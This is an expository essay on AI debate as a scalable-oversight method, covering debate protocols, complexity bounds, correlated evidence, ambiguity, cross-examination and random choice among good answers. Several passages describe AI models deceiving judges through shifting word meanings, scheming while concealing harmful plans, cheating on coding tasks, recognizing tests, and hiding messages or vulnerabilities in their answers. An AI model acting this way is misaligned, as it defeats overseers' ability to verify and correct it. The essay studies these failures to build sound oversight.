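However, the class of problems is the same as before. An honest proof with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100, and Bob rejects it in the first round unless the parties have set the limit that high and accepted the tradeoff. Barnes's objection to prover-estimator debate therefore applies here too. Not all of Alice's arguments need to be stable, but she must find one stable tree and be able to answer every subclaim in it.

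### What Bob has to compute

Li and colleagues describe Bob's strategy as efficiently computable. This is clearly true for a majority vote, where symmetry gives the weights. It is less clear for a general aggregator, because the dual program has one constraint for every sensitive block. In a majority vote with 66 of 99 papers in support, half of all possible lists of answers would reverse the majority, so the program has 2^98 constraints, or about 3 × 10^29.

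Standard methods can solve a linear program with that many constraints if they have a fast way to find a constraint that a proposed solution violates. Here, a violated constraint corresponds to a set of subclaims that would flip the verdict but has a total weight below 1. If the aggregator can be any program, even deciding whether some set flips the verdict is a version of the satisfiability problem, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm. The theorem gives a running time for Alice but none for this step.

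The difficulty matters less when claims split into few parts. With 20 subclaims there are at most about a million constraints, which a computer can handle. The parties also choose the aggregator in advance, so they can pick one with a simple solution, such as a vote or a threshold. A rule with many interacting conditions and exceptions, like those in a tax code, might not have a simple solution.

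### Why a black box sets the limit

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Their lower bound holds even when Bob is honest and works with the judge, both can see the whole tree from the beginning, and they may question Alice as much as they like. It assumes that they can learn the answers at the leaves only by asking the human oracle, and that each leaf has a different question.

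Suppose every step in the tree has fractional block sensitivity at least ρ, Alice's conclusion is true, and Bob and the judge ask m questions in total. The proof constructs a second human oracle that disagrees with the first on a few leaves, just enough to make the conclusion false. It chooses those leaves using the packing weights from the first linear program. Sensitivities multiply from level to level, so the whole tree has sensitivity at least ρ^d. If we pick a sensitive block at random according to these weights, each leaf falls inside it with probability at most ρ^(−d). On average, at most m × ρ^(−d) of the questions fall inside the block, so there is some block that Bob and the judge hit with probability at most m × ρ^(−d).

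If Alice tells exactly the same story with the second oracle, Bob and the judge will notice the difference only if they happen to ask about a leaf in that block. To be right at least 95% of the time with each oracle, they need at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is 58 questions. The protocol uses 191 runs, a little over three times this minimum. The bound holds for each tree separately, which is why Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal.

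The bound of 58 questions limits how much the whole procedure can save, because it counts Bob's questions together with the judge's. People don't have to answer all 58, since in practice Bob answers his own questions by predicting what people would say. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human answer in this setting, but Bob has to go through all 970,299 leaves to find the step to dispute.

The black box matters for the second oracle because the proof treats every possible pattern of human answers as a person who might exist. Real judgments are far more regular. Someone who accepts a statistical method in one paper will usually accept it in the next, and a person whose answers differed only on the leaves that suit Alice might be impossible. The obstacle therefore comes from assuming, as all earlier theory of debate does, that human judgment has no structure that the debaters or the judge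 can use.

### Ways past the limit

Bob might use his own ability to check Alice's answers. If human answers really were arbitrary, nobody, including Alice, could know a fragile conclusion without consulting a large number of them. So if she knows it with less work, she must be relying on some regularity in the subject or in how people judge it. A Bob with the same training has learned that regularity too. If her argument is sound, he could check her 99 answers at each level and would find nothing wrong.

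But this does not help with obfuscated arguments, where neither debater has a shortcut, and a dishonest Bob can pretend that a sound argument is obfuscated. A protocol that exploited Bob's ability would have to establish whether he could have found an error if there were one, which is the problem Barnes left open. Li and colleagues suggest that Bob might take advantage of the limits on Alice's computing power, but they have no protocol for this.

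One could also use the internal structure of the computation instead of treating it as a black box. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast verifier of any true claim in PSPACE, the same class that debate reaches with two provers. The method rewrites the computation as arithmetic. "X and Y" becomes X times Y, "not X" becomes 1 − X, and the verifier tests the result at random numbers instead of only at 0 and 1. A false claim that differs from the truth in one place then differs almost everywhere, so a random test is very likely to catch even a single hidden error.

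These methods require the verifier to have a formula for every part of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgment. A person can say whether a study is sound, but cannot give the value of that judgment at a point between two studies. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the methods will carry over to human judgment, because the verifier would have to read the code that implements it. They allow that a weaker assumption than full access to that code might be enough.

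### Proofs from a single model

*How to Avoid Debate*, by Liyan Chen, Kalai and Xi, tries two such assumptions and drops the second debater. It starts from a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, who proved that no single-prover method works for every computation that consults a black box. The reason is again fragility, since the verifier has to check every answer from the box if the output depends on all of them.

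They first assume that the computation is ε-robust, meaning its output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. One of their protocols then works like an audit.

1. The prover carries out the whole task and records every question to the human oracle, along with the answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. After that it cannot change an entry without the verifier noticing.
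3. It proves, with a standard cryptographic method, that the task gives the claimed result if the recorded answers are correct.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and people answer those questions.

If ε is 0.01, people answer 200 questions, however long the task is. A false result requires more than 1% of the record to be wrong, and the chance that 200 random checks all miss these errors is about 13%. Repeating the audit reduces this chance. The protocol is secure only against provers that cannot break the cryptography. Another version is secure against provers with unlimited computing power, but it needs more rounds, and the number of human answers grows when later questions depend on earlier ones.

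Li and colleagues show that robustness is the special case of low fractional block sensitivity in which the checker gives every answer the same weight. Equal weights can waste checks. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, the checker gains nothing by checking the 33 she has conceded. If 17 of the 66 answers are false, one random check among all 99 finds a false answer 17% of the time, compared with 26% for one among the 66.

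The larger difference is how much work the prover has to do. In the three-level tree, if every true claim rests on 66 true subclaims out of 99, 4,913 well-placed errors can flip the result. Those errors make up about half a percent of the leaves, so the audit takes about 400 human answers, but the prover must first predict the answers for all 970,299 leaves. In a debate, Alice answers 297 subclaims per run, provided that she can judge the high-level ones without working through everything below them. The audit also needs a complete description of the task in advance, while a debater can break the task down as she goes. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open how to verify tasks that nobody knows how to describe, which are common in scalable oversight.

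Their second assumption is that the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. The prover encodes all its questions in one polynomial and all the answers in another, commits to both, and reveals their values at a random point that the verifier chooses. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so checking this one point will almost certainly expose even a single false answer anywhere in the record. The verifier therefore needs to ask the oracle only one question, even for a completely fragile computation.

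This gets past the lower bound because the oracle now has a lot of structure. However, the random point usually does not correspond to any real question, so a person could not answer it. The method suits databases better. A standard formula extends any database to a low-degree polynomial, although evaluating that polynomial at a random point generally involves every entry. Chen, Kalai and Xi regard the result as a first step toward oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. If such a model could learn human judgment in some domain, the lower bound would not apply there, but they have not yet proved a theorem for this case.

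### Arguments with a few fragile steps

Few real arguments are entirely fragile or entirely stable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expects most arguments to contain at least one fragile step. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, gives the example of a debater who explains what a question means and then presents many pieces of evidence, which do not matter if the interpretation is wrong.

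When such a step appears in the tree as a subclaim, the number of runs increases modestly. Suppose the conclusion requires both a correct interpretation of the question and support from a majority of the 99 papers, and 66 support it. The interpretation forms a sensitive block by itself, so it raises ρ by exactly 1, from 3.9 to 4.9. The parties must then raise the limit from 4 to 5. A dishonest Alice can use the higher limit at every level, so the number of runs at depth three rises from 191 to 373. With ten fragile steps alongside the vote, the limit would be 14 and the number of runs would be about 8,200, a large increase but still far below the number of leaves.

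An unlisted step is more dangerous. The rule that a majority of published papers settles the question assumes that journals did not reject most of the contrary findings. If this assumption is not among the subclaims, Bob cannot sample it, and ρ does not reflect the risk. According to AISI, the prover-estimator theorems assume that everyone, including Bob, knows which parts of a computation are fragile, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

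Debaters could prove some fragile steps formally instead of debating them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the hope that important problems divide into mathematical claims, which depend precisely on every step, and empirical ones, which do not. If so, debaters could supply machine-checkable proofs of the mathematical subclaims, in a language such as Lean, and debate the rest. The honest debater could then defend the argument about primality tests, because its lemmas have formal proofs and the false claim about factors has none. This approach would not help with long chains of informal reasoning about physics, which Barnes's experiments largely consisted of.

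Another possibility is to aim to prevent only intentional mistakes. Fractional block sensitivity assumes that errors fall where they do the most damage, as they would if Alice chose them. Accidental errors are usually less harmful. If 52 of 99 papers support a claim, a liar can overturn the majority by misjudging three supporting papers. Three errors on papers chosen at random overturn it only 14% of the time, because all three must fall on supporting papers. AISI expects the harm from a mistake to depend on how strategic it is, and asks for a proof that preventing intentional mistakes requires less stability than preventing all mistakes.

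Such a proof would need a definition that separates deliberate errors from accidental ones, and Alice has an incentive to make the first look like the second. AISI tentatively suggests defining honesty by what Alice could have recognized. Her argument would count as honest if no small computation built from her abilities could tell its correct versions from its incorrect ones much better than chance. An error she could not have detected would then be excusable, even if it overturned the conclusion. But in an obfuscated argument, Alice knows the conclusion is false even though she cannot detect the false step. The definition would therefore have to test her knowledge of the whole argument as well as of each step.

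## When pieces of evidence are not independent

A debater can try to make a fragile argument stable by backing each step with several pieces of evidence. The idea goes back to John von Neumann, who in 1956 studied how to build a reliable machine out of unreliable parts. He used several copies of each part and took the majority of their outputs, so the machine kept working when a minority of the copies failed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this idea to evidence, but their method works only if the pieces don't fail together.

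### Replacing one judgment with a vote

Suppose an argument depends on whether a drug lowers blood pressure. The debaters ask a person to judge this from each of nine clinical trials separately, rather than from one, and take the majority answer.

The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate uses the term "s-supportedness" for the condition this requires. For every question to the human oracle in the argument, there must be s other questions, each about a separate piece of evidence. Each of these must give the right answer to the original question with probability at least 1 − ε/4n, whatever the answers about the other pieces are. The permitted error, ε/4n, is the same as for Alice's own answers. For an ε of 0.1 and an input of 1,000 bits, it is one in 40,000.

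Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose such a strict figure for convenience. Pieces of evidence that are right only two thirds of the time would also work, because a majority vote among about 140 of them meets the same standard if their errors are independent.

The definition is demanding because it must hold "whatever the answers about the other pieces turn out to be". Even if eight drug trials have misled the judge, the ninth must still be almost certainly right. Real evidence seldom meets this condition, since most people would doubt the ninth trial if the other eight were flawed.

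### What a shared cause does

If their errors are independent, nine trials that are each right 80% of the time give a wrong majority about 2% of the time. Suppose instead that all the trials used the same model of blood pressure monitor, and a fault in it makes them all wrong at once 10% of the time. Each trial can still be right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is wrong at least 10% of the time, however many trials use the monitor.

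| Number of trials, each right 80% of the time | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 10.0% |

A judge who overlooks the possible shared fault will be far too confident. Suppose that before the trials the drug was as likely to work as not, and that all nine trials favor it. If the trials are independent, the odds that it works are about 262,000 to 1. If they might share the fault, the odds are about 3 to 1, slightly worse than the 4 to 1 from a single trial. Eight trials in favor and one against would be much stronger evidence, because the fault would make all nine wrong, so a split result rules it out.

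*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a 2026 forum note by an independent author, derives two consequences for debate. First, checking pieces of evidence one at a time does not reveal the correlation between their errors, because each piece has the same error rate as it would if it were independent. Second, the correlation limits how much the evidence can be worth. On a scale from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always coincide, the number of independent pieces the evidence is worth is at most one divided by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.01, ten billion pieces are worth at most 100 independent ones. In the faulty monitor example, the correlation is about 0.44, and the nine trials are worth about two independent ones.

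Errors do more damage when they give the wrong side a bare majority than when they have a single shared cause, which the note mistakenly calls the worst case. Suppose that 36% of the time exactly five of the nine trials fail, chosen at random, and none fail otherwise. Each trial is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is wrong 36% of the time. That is 1.8 times the 20% error rate of a single trial, and 1.8 is the fractional block sensitivity of a unanimous vote of nine.

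### Completeness and confidence in the verdict

A lack of independent evidence affects completeness first. If an honest Alice knows the right answer but cannot find enough independent evidence for it, she has no stable argument, and the debate fails to establish that answer. This makes debate less useful, but Bob can still beat wrong answers.

Confidence in the verdict is a separate matter, and dependence threatens it. Once the debaters have replaced a judgment with a vote, the debate is about how the vote comes out. Soundness means that Alice cannot get away with misreporting the vote, but it does not mean that the majority is right. In the example, Alice can truthfully report that all nine trials favor the drug. The judge accepts her report because Bob finds nothing false in it, but the drug may still not work. Training would punish neither debater, since neither has lied. For this reason,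 Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that independence is necessary for safety whenever debaters use the vote, although stability by itself is not.

The protocol of Li and colleagues builds the same assumption into its aggregator, which is defined to return the right verdict when all the answers about the subclaims are right. People must also be able to confirm easily that it does. This handles some shared errors. If the 66 supporting papers in their example all reuse one faulty dataset, then all 66 of Alice's claims that a paper is correct are false, and any claim Bob picks will be a false one. A shared fault is therefore easier to find than a few scattered ones, provided that later rounds can expose it and the judge can recognize it. When nobody in the debate can recognize the fault, every leaf looks true, and running the debate again gives the same result.

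### Open questions about independence

AISI lists the independence of evidence as a separate research problem and asks, among other things, which notion of independence the proofs need. A weaker condition than s-supportedness might be enough, but weaker conditions can require many more pieces of evidence. For example, if the pieces are fully independent and each is right 80% of the time, the majority of 37 pieces is wrong less than one time in 40,000. If the pieces are only pairwise independent, the standard bound requires about 71,000 of them to guarantee the same error rate.

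The 2026 change in the definition of stability makes the question harder. Suppose a conclusion has ten necessary steps, each backed by a majority vote among nine pieces of evidence. Under the 2025 definition, which limited errors in conditional probabilities, Bob might give every piece a 10% chance of being false regardless of the earlier answers. The conclusion would still be about 99% likely. If each step instead rested on a single piece of evidence with the same 10% chance of being false, the conclusion would be only about 35% likely.

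Under the revised definition, which limits only the overall chance that each piece of evidence is false, Bob can allege that a hidden cause has made five of the nine pieces for one step false, without saying which step. If he is right, the conclusion is certainly false, yet each piece has only about a 6% overall chance of being false. Measured by fractional block sensitivity, the argument becomes more fragile with voting, and ρ rises from 10 to 18. Voting helps an honest Alice only if something stops Bob from inventing shared causes, and researchers don't yet know what form of independence could do that.

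People may also be unable to tell when evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that no series of questions to the human oracle can verify s-supportedness, so someone has to know how the evidence was produced. They compare stability to a routine check in reviews of scientific literature, in which researchers leave out one study at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. This check reveals when a conclusion depends on a single study, but it misses a fault the studies share, because leaving out one of nine faulty trials still leaves eight.

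The forum note suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates by the same prover and distrusting the vote when the estimate is high. It acknowledges that a patient Alice could behave well until she had built a clean record. The method would also need past questions whose answers people have since learned by other means.

Debate might be able to settle whether pieces of evidence are independent. If two trials share a dataset and Bob knows it, he can name the dataset and the judge can look it up. Alice has the harder task, because to show that the trials are independent she must rule out every possible shared cause. A dishonest Bob can allege a shared cause that he cannot name, just as he can allege an error somewhere in a long proof. If Alice responds with several pieces of evidence that the trials are independent, the judge has to ask whether those are independent too. AISI thinks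 special methods might resolve questions about independence more efficiently than other questions.

It is also unclear which subjects commonly have independent evidence. AISI recommends starting with engineering, mathematics and scientific research, and expects that the right notion of independence may differ between experimental data and abstract argument. How common independent evidence is probably varies within subjects too. Tests of a computer program can fail for unrelated reasons, but if one programmer wrote them all from the same misreading of the specification, the program can pass every test and still be wrong.

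### Safety research written by AI

Dependence matters a great deal when AI systems produce the evidence about their own successors. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which AI agents research whether the next generation of agents is safe. Their research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The paper argues that this assessment could be badly overconfident even assuming that the agents doing the research are not scheming.

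In their example, the agents write ten papers, each with some evidence that the next agent is not scheming, and all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how such agents behave. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before the papers and each paper alone would halve the odds. Treated as independent, the ten papers reduce the chance to about 0.1%. If the shared theory means they provide only as much evidence as one paper, the chance is 33%. Treating the papers as independent can therefore be a mistake even if each paper is correct.

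Bowkis and colleagues attribute correlations between pieces of evidence to agents that share weights and training data, human reviewers who share biases, and common methods and assumptions. Human research has some of these problems too, but training agents on human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers miss, and a larger volume of papers leaves more room for hidden connections. A group of papers can also be dependent even when every pair is independent, so checking pairs is not enough.

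The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it could not do so fails at once. A commenter on the paper's forum summary, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, compares this to the pricing of mortgage investments before 2008. Analysts used data from a period when house prices had only risen to estimate how often loans would default together, and the estimates failed when prices fell.

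According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing debate protocols do not solve the problem, because they combine subclaims by deduction, whereas a safety assessment has to combine correlated probabilities. In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives conditional probabilities, which partly addresses the problem, but the protocol does not test whether ten true reports justify the conclusion.

One possible remedy is to diagram which pieces of evidence depend on which, as engineers have proposed for safety cases. Another is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results that people can check. The agent could instead pick out the most important papers, which would also reduce the number of correlations, but reviewers would then have to trust its choice.

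The case rests mostly on reasoning. The error rates that Bowkis and colleagues cite, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, are for single outputs and do not measure how errors coincide. Some informal evidence suggests that errors spread between systems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models getting a key point wrong on very hard tasks, apparently because another AI's output had misled them.

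The best reply comes from another commenter on the forum summary, who argues that people already discount work they do not fully trust, so AI-written research will change their minds less. Millions of AI-written papers might move them only as far as thousands of human-written ones would. They would stay close to their earlier opinions, and the main problem would be weak evidence and slow progress rather than false confidence.

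This is plausible for reviewers who know roughly how unreliable the papers are. However, even if reviewers discount each paper, their total weight can still grow without limit. If all the papers rest on one assumption, thousands of them are worth no more than one, so reviewers would need to cap the weight of the whole collection. To set the cap, they would have to know how correlated the papers are. The commenter also accepts that confirmation bias will make some people overconfident.

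Some safety research is easier to check. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that the best methods found by automated researchers significantly reduced ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks measure, including deception and flattery. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) hopes that automated experiments can help test the oversight methods that harder research will need. But someone still has to judge what the benchmark scores imply about a model's behavior in use. If the model can recognize when it is being tested, good scores on all ten benchmarks could be misleading for the same reason.

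## Vague claims and questions without a settled answer

A debate can go wrong even when both sides agree on every fact, if a word in the argument has more than one meaning. The theorems exclude this ambiguity. In the model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, the human oracle answers each question with yes or no, and every claim has one correct answer. Li and colleagues keep this model in their 2026 protocol, although they note that many tasks have "inherently subjective or fuzzy descriptions".

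### One word in two senses

Barnes and colleagues describe the simplest form of the trick, in which a dishonest debater claims that X is true and that X implies Y, but X has two meanings. In one sense X is true but does not imply Y, and in the other X implies Y but is false. When the opponent attacks either claim, the debater uses the sense that makes that claim true. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

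Suppose Alice claims that a training method is safe, meaning that the models it produces will not carry out harmful plans. In fact, these models never say anything they believe to be false, but some have harmful plans that they do not mention. Alice breaks her claim into two subclaims, and each of those into two more, under the rule that every subclaim must hold.

| Alice's claims | If "honest" means never lying | If "honest" also means disclosing harmful plans |
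|---|---|---|
| 1. Models trained this way are honest. | True | False |
| 1a. In 10,000 varied test conversations, the models never said anything they believed to be false. | True | True |
| 1b. Models that never do so in such a test are honest. | True | False |
| 2. Honest models will not carry out harmful plans. | False | True |
| 2a. Honest models tell their developers about any harmful plans they have. | False | True |
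| 2b. The developers stop every harmful plan they hear about. | True | True |

If "honest" has the same meaning throughout, whichever of the two it is, exactly one of the four claims at the bottom is false. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, ρ is then 2 at each level, so Bob has a one in four chance of reaching the false claim, and a few repetitions will probably expose Alice. But a judge who sees only 1b will naturally take "honest" in the first sense, and a judge who sees only 2a will take it in the second. Judges will then accept all four claims, so Bob has no chance of reaching one they would reject, however many times the debate is repeated.

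In the proof, a wrong verdict means Alice gave at least one false answer, but here the judge would accept every answer she gave. Checking every leaf would not help. Buhl and colleagues list shifting definitions, which they call gerrymandering, among the reasons even the full computation M might accept a false claim.

### Ambiguity in the physics debates

Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem when they began to narrow each round to one part of an argument. Each part lost much of its context, and a debater had only 250 characters to state and support a claim. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice does increase, but the displacement of the ice and air together does not.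 The debater used "displacement" in the first sense to defend the increase and in the second to defend the spill.

The phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" could also refer to the volume of ice below the waterline or to the water that the iceberg's weight displaces, and it could include displaced air. "Weight" was ambiguous too, because it could either include or ignore the slight upward push of the surrounding air.

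A judge cannot rule against everyone who makes an ambiguous statement, because honest debaters make them too. The honest debater can ask for a definition, which works if a phrase has only two meanings and a short answer can separate them. With an unfamiliar concept, the definition contains other terms that need defining, and the judge may reach the reading limit while two meanings are still possible. Dishonest debaters also stalled. When asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied, one asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. Explaining to the judge that a phrase had changed meaning between rounds did not work reliably either.

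A debater can't always define a claim completely. Suppose, for example, that a computation takes 2^n steps, and describing its full memory at any one moment would take more text than the whole debate. Alice claims a false final result and gives a short, ambiguous description of the memory at the halfway point. The correct halfway state differs in at least one bit from the state that leads to Alice's result, so Bob can respond in this round by asking her for that bit. Her answer makes her claim about one half of the computation false, and he attacks that half.

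After another round or two, the descriptions of the memory at the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all ambiguous. A huge number of middle states fit some reading of the beginning, and a huge number fit some reading of the end, even if none fits both. Bob would have to ask far too many questions to find out which half is wrong.

### Questioning a copy of the opponent

Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument later came under attack, so it cannot adjust its definitions to defend that part. The 2020 rules limit each question and answer to 200 characters. A debater may ask the same question about ten times and show the judge only the most useful answer, so the rest of the questioning takes none of the judge's time.

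In the safety example, Bob would ask a copy of Alice whether a model is honest if it never lies but keeps a harmful plan to itself. If the copy says yes, he attacks 2a, and if it says no, he attacks 1b. If it gives both answers at different times, he shows the judge the contradiction.

The same method works for the long computation. The copy's answers cannot depend on the later debate, so Bob can proceed as if Alice had written down the full memory at every step. For debaters with unlimited computing power, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose answers may need exponentially long proofs. Barnes and colleagues also found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but did not measure how often it succeeded.

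They saw several ways it could fail. A copy might evade the question by saying that it is "framed in the wrong way". Bob can quote this if Alice later relies on the claim, but they thought a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still win. They also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, in which case training might never settle. Alice wants all her copies to give the same answer without Bob predicting it, but Bob is also a copy of her. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to agree on one.

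Bob also has to be able to predict the copy's answers. Barnes and colleagues assumed that he could, since debaters who are copies of each other know the same things. A commenter on their write-up objected that two copies could use their computation for different things, each working out the details of its own position. Someone suggested in reply that both debaters could be run as two outputs of a single model, so that they share its internal computation as well as its weights.

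Honest debaters can contradict themselves too. In experiments with people, a teammate who had not seen the later rounds could stand in for a copy of the debater. A second commenter proposed that a debater should lose outright if the teammate answered a yes-or-no question differently, but then noticed that the opponent could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people might well disagree about it.

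Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, because Bob's only task is to assign probabilities. AISI lists bringing back counterarguments and cross-examination as an open problem, and asks whether techniques from multi-prover interactive proofs would help. In these proofs, a verifier questions several provers separately so that they cannot coordinate their answers.

Cross-examination can settle what a debater meant, but the original question may also be ambiguous. In their later experiments, Barnes and Christiano appointed a "question-definer", who ruled on the wording of the physics problems without seeing the debate. Outside an experiment, the person who asked the question would have to do this, and they may never have considered the case that matters, such as a model that never lies but conceals its plans.

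### Probabilities and vague words

Bob can express doubt in prover-estimator debate, which might make it seem better suited to ambiguity. Suppose he gives even odds to the two meanings of "honest" in the safety example. Claims 1 and 2 then each have a 50% chance of being true, and he can specify that they are never true together, so the conclusion correctly gets a probability of zero.

But only one of the two claims goes on to the next round, with Bob's 50% attached, and it loses its link to the other claim. Alice picks claim 1, says 50% is too low, and supports the claim with 1a and 1b, which a judge would accept. She wins the bet, and could have won the same way with claim 2. Bob can avoid the loss only by rating the false conclusion as probable from the start.

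The protocol treats Bob's 50% as uncertainty about a fact. If he is unsure whether a model lied in a certain conversation, more evidence could reveal the answer, and his estimate can be more or less accurate. But when a word's meaning is indeterminate, people can have all the evidence and still not know whether it applies. Suppose a model never lies but leaves out a detail that its developers would have found mildly interesting. No further test will show whether the model is honest, so a probability that it is honest can't be accurate or inaccurate.

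The number could represent the share of people who would call the model honest, much as doubly-efficient debate treats disputed judgments. Researchers could measure that share, but using it would not keep the meaning of "honest" consistent between claims. If half of people always use "honest" in the first sense and the other half always use it in the second, half will accept claim 1 and half will accept claim 2. Multiplying these shares as if the two answers were independent gives the conclusion 25% support, although nobody accepts both claims.

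Some claims may be neither true nor false. Barnes and Christiano's example is "The King of France is bald", because France has no king. They changed their rules so that judges choose the better of two answers to a question instead of deciding whether a claim is true. A debater can then answer that there is no king, which is better than answering yes or no.

A commenter on the earlier write-up raises a similar question, "Are viruses alive?" People have dealt with it by learning how viruses work and no longer insisting on a category, and a debate could do the same by declaring a tie. The commenter points out that a tie does not help if the question is which of two actions is right, because someone still has to choose.

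### Proving honesty instead of correctness

The theorems compare Alice's answer with the correct one. According to AISI, they guarantee nothing when no perfect answer exists, and the debate could output anything. Buhl and colleagues avoid part of the problem by restricting their safety case to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excluding value judgments. But one of their sample tasks is to determine which rule is "appropriate" for storing context in a piece of software, and people could reasonably disagree about that.

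AISI proposes trying to prove that Alice is honest, which is weaker than proving her correct. Buhl and colleagues had defined honesty as giving correct answers, but in AISI's proposal an honest Alice may be wrong. Debate would at least return her genuine best guess. AISI hopes this weaker goal would also require less stability and computing power.

Its initial guess at a definition is the test that came up with deliberate and accidental errors, which asks what Alice could have recognized. The exact version uses the notation of prover-estimator debate:

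- M(x) is the step-by-step computation, including human judgments, that answers the question x. A run of it can come out correct or incorrect.
- 𝒜 is the set of functions that debaters like Alice can compute. It represents everything she is able to do.
- An 𝒜-circuit is a procedure that can call on any of these functions at each step. A small one might ask a fresh copy of Alice several questions about a run and combine the answers.

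Alice is honest if no small 𝒜-circuit can beat chance by more than a fixed multiple of ε at telling correct runs from incorrect ones.

For example, take 100 correct runs and 100 incorrect ones in random order. Guessing sorts about 100 of the 200 correctly. If asking a fresh copy of Alice sorts 160 correctly, she could recognize most of her errors, so she does not count as honest. If no small procedure sorts more than 102 correctly, one percentage point better than guessing, her errors count as honest mistakes for an ε of about 0.01.

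The soundness proof of prover-estimator debate already applies tests of this kind to Bob's probabilities, and the definition of honesty applies them to Alice's work.

Her intentions do not matter under this definition. She is honest if she guesses at random about something that no model like her could work out, but not if she could have found the answer, because a small circuit could then find it and compare it with her guess.

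The definition also still depends on a difference between correct and incorrect runs, so it addresses uncertainty but not vagueness. The difference makes sense when an answer exists but is out of Alice's reach, such as the result of an experiment that nobody has run. It doesn't help decide whether the model that left out a mildly interesting detail is honest, because neither answer is correct. Even for uncertainty, AISI has no theorem yet and leaves open whether this definition would reduce the need for stability.

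### Choosing among good answers

Many questions have more than one good answer, so a model can give only good answers and still choose which ones to give. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) considers a model that advises researchers on which experiments to run first. Each piece of advice is sound, but the model consistently fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked. A model that writes code could favor programs that leave openings for later attacks, or use its choices to send hidden messages. If each question has eight equally good answers, each choice can carry three bits of information, so 1,000 answers can carry 3,000 bits, enough for about 375 characters of text.

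Pfau and Irving want the model to choose at random among the good answers so that it cannot exploit its freedom to choose. Rewarding variety is not enough, because a model could rename the variables in a program and keep the same security weakness. Another standard technique is to compute a k-bit hash (a scrambled numerical summary) of each answer and accept only answers whose hash is zero. But a model needs around 2^k attempts to find one, and k might have to be in the thousands, since a model can vary hundreds of lines of code. AISI notes that with a small k, the model could keep rewording its preferred answer until the hash was zero.

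Pfau and Irving propose a game instead.

1. Bob sees the question and secretly chooses a test that labels some answers bad.
2. Alice answers the question without knowing the test.
3. If her answer passes the test, she wins.
4. If it fails, Bob wins if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and passes. Otherwise, Alice wins.

With eight equally good answers and unlimited computing power, Alice's best strategy is to give each answer equally often. Bob picks one of the eight at random, labels it bad, and wins an eighth of the time. If Alice gave her favorite answer half the time, Bob could label that one bad and win half the time.

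Some of Alice's random answers may still be harmful. Pfau and Irving assume that near every bad answer there is a good one with a similar score, such as the same program without its weakness. Under this assumption, at least half of her answers will be good, a goal they call weak. This is poor protection if one bad program can do serious damage, but it helps more against a plan that depends on many answers. If a plan needs 20 harmful answers in a row, and each answer has an independent 50% chance of being harmful, the plan succeeds about once in a million attempts.

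To make the game practical, Bob could use short prompts as tests. An answer would fail if adding the prompt lowered the probability that a language model assigned to the answer. Short prompts can describe many properties that matter for safety, but not an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would gain nothing from varying the names.

A commenter objected that if Bob can test for harmful answers, he can also test for harmless ones. A consistently harmless Alice would be predictable, so Bob would label harmless answers bad, and the game would reward her for being harmful about half the time. The authors replied that few short prompts concern safety, so most tests would only push a harmless Alice to vary harmless features. They added that an Alice with a hidden goal would struggle to pursue it across many questions. They conceded that making harmful answers rare would require a much stronger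 assumption, and doubted that this assumption would hold for security weaknesses in code.

The commenter preferred to train the model to stay close to how a person would continue the work, since exploits would probably look unusual by that standard. The authors answered that this would hold the model near human ability and require people to keep supplying examples. They suggested testing their own method by teaching a model to write code with vulnerabilities, training it in the game, and checking whether the vulnerability rate fell back to normal.

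## Systematic errors in human judgment

A debate ends when a person answers a question, and that person may answer wrongly even if the question is clearly worded. The harm depends largely on whether other people, or the same person on another day, would make the same mistake.

### Errors that repetition does not remove

Suppose 101 people judge whether a study's statistics are sound, and the majority decides. If each person independently has a 40% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. But if the study has a subtle feature that misleads 60% of people, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and a larger panel would be wrong even more often.

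When one judge holds a mistaken belief, asking that judge again does not help, but other judges can outvote them. If most judges hold the belief, adding more only makes the wrong answer look more certain. AISI expects this to be common, and describes the biases of human judges as highly correlated across time and across judges. A familiar example is confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) treats it as a challenge for scalable oversight.

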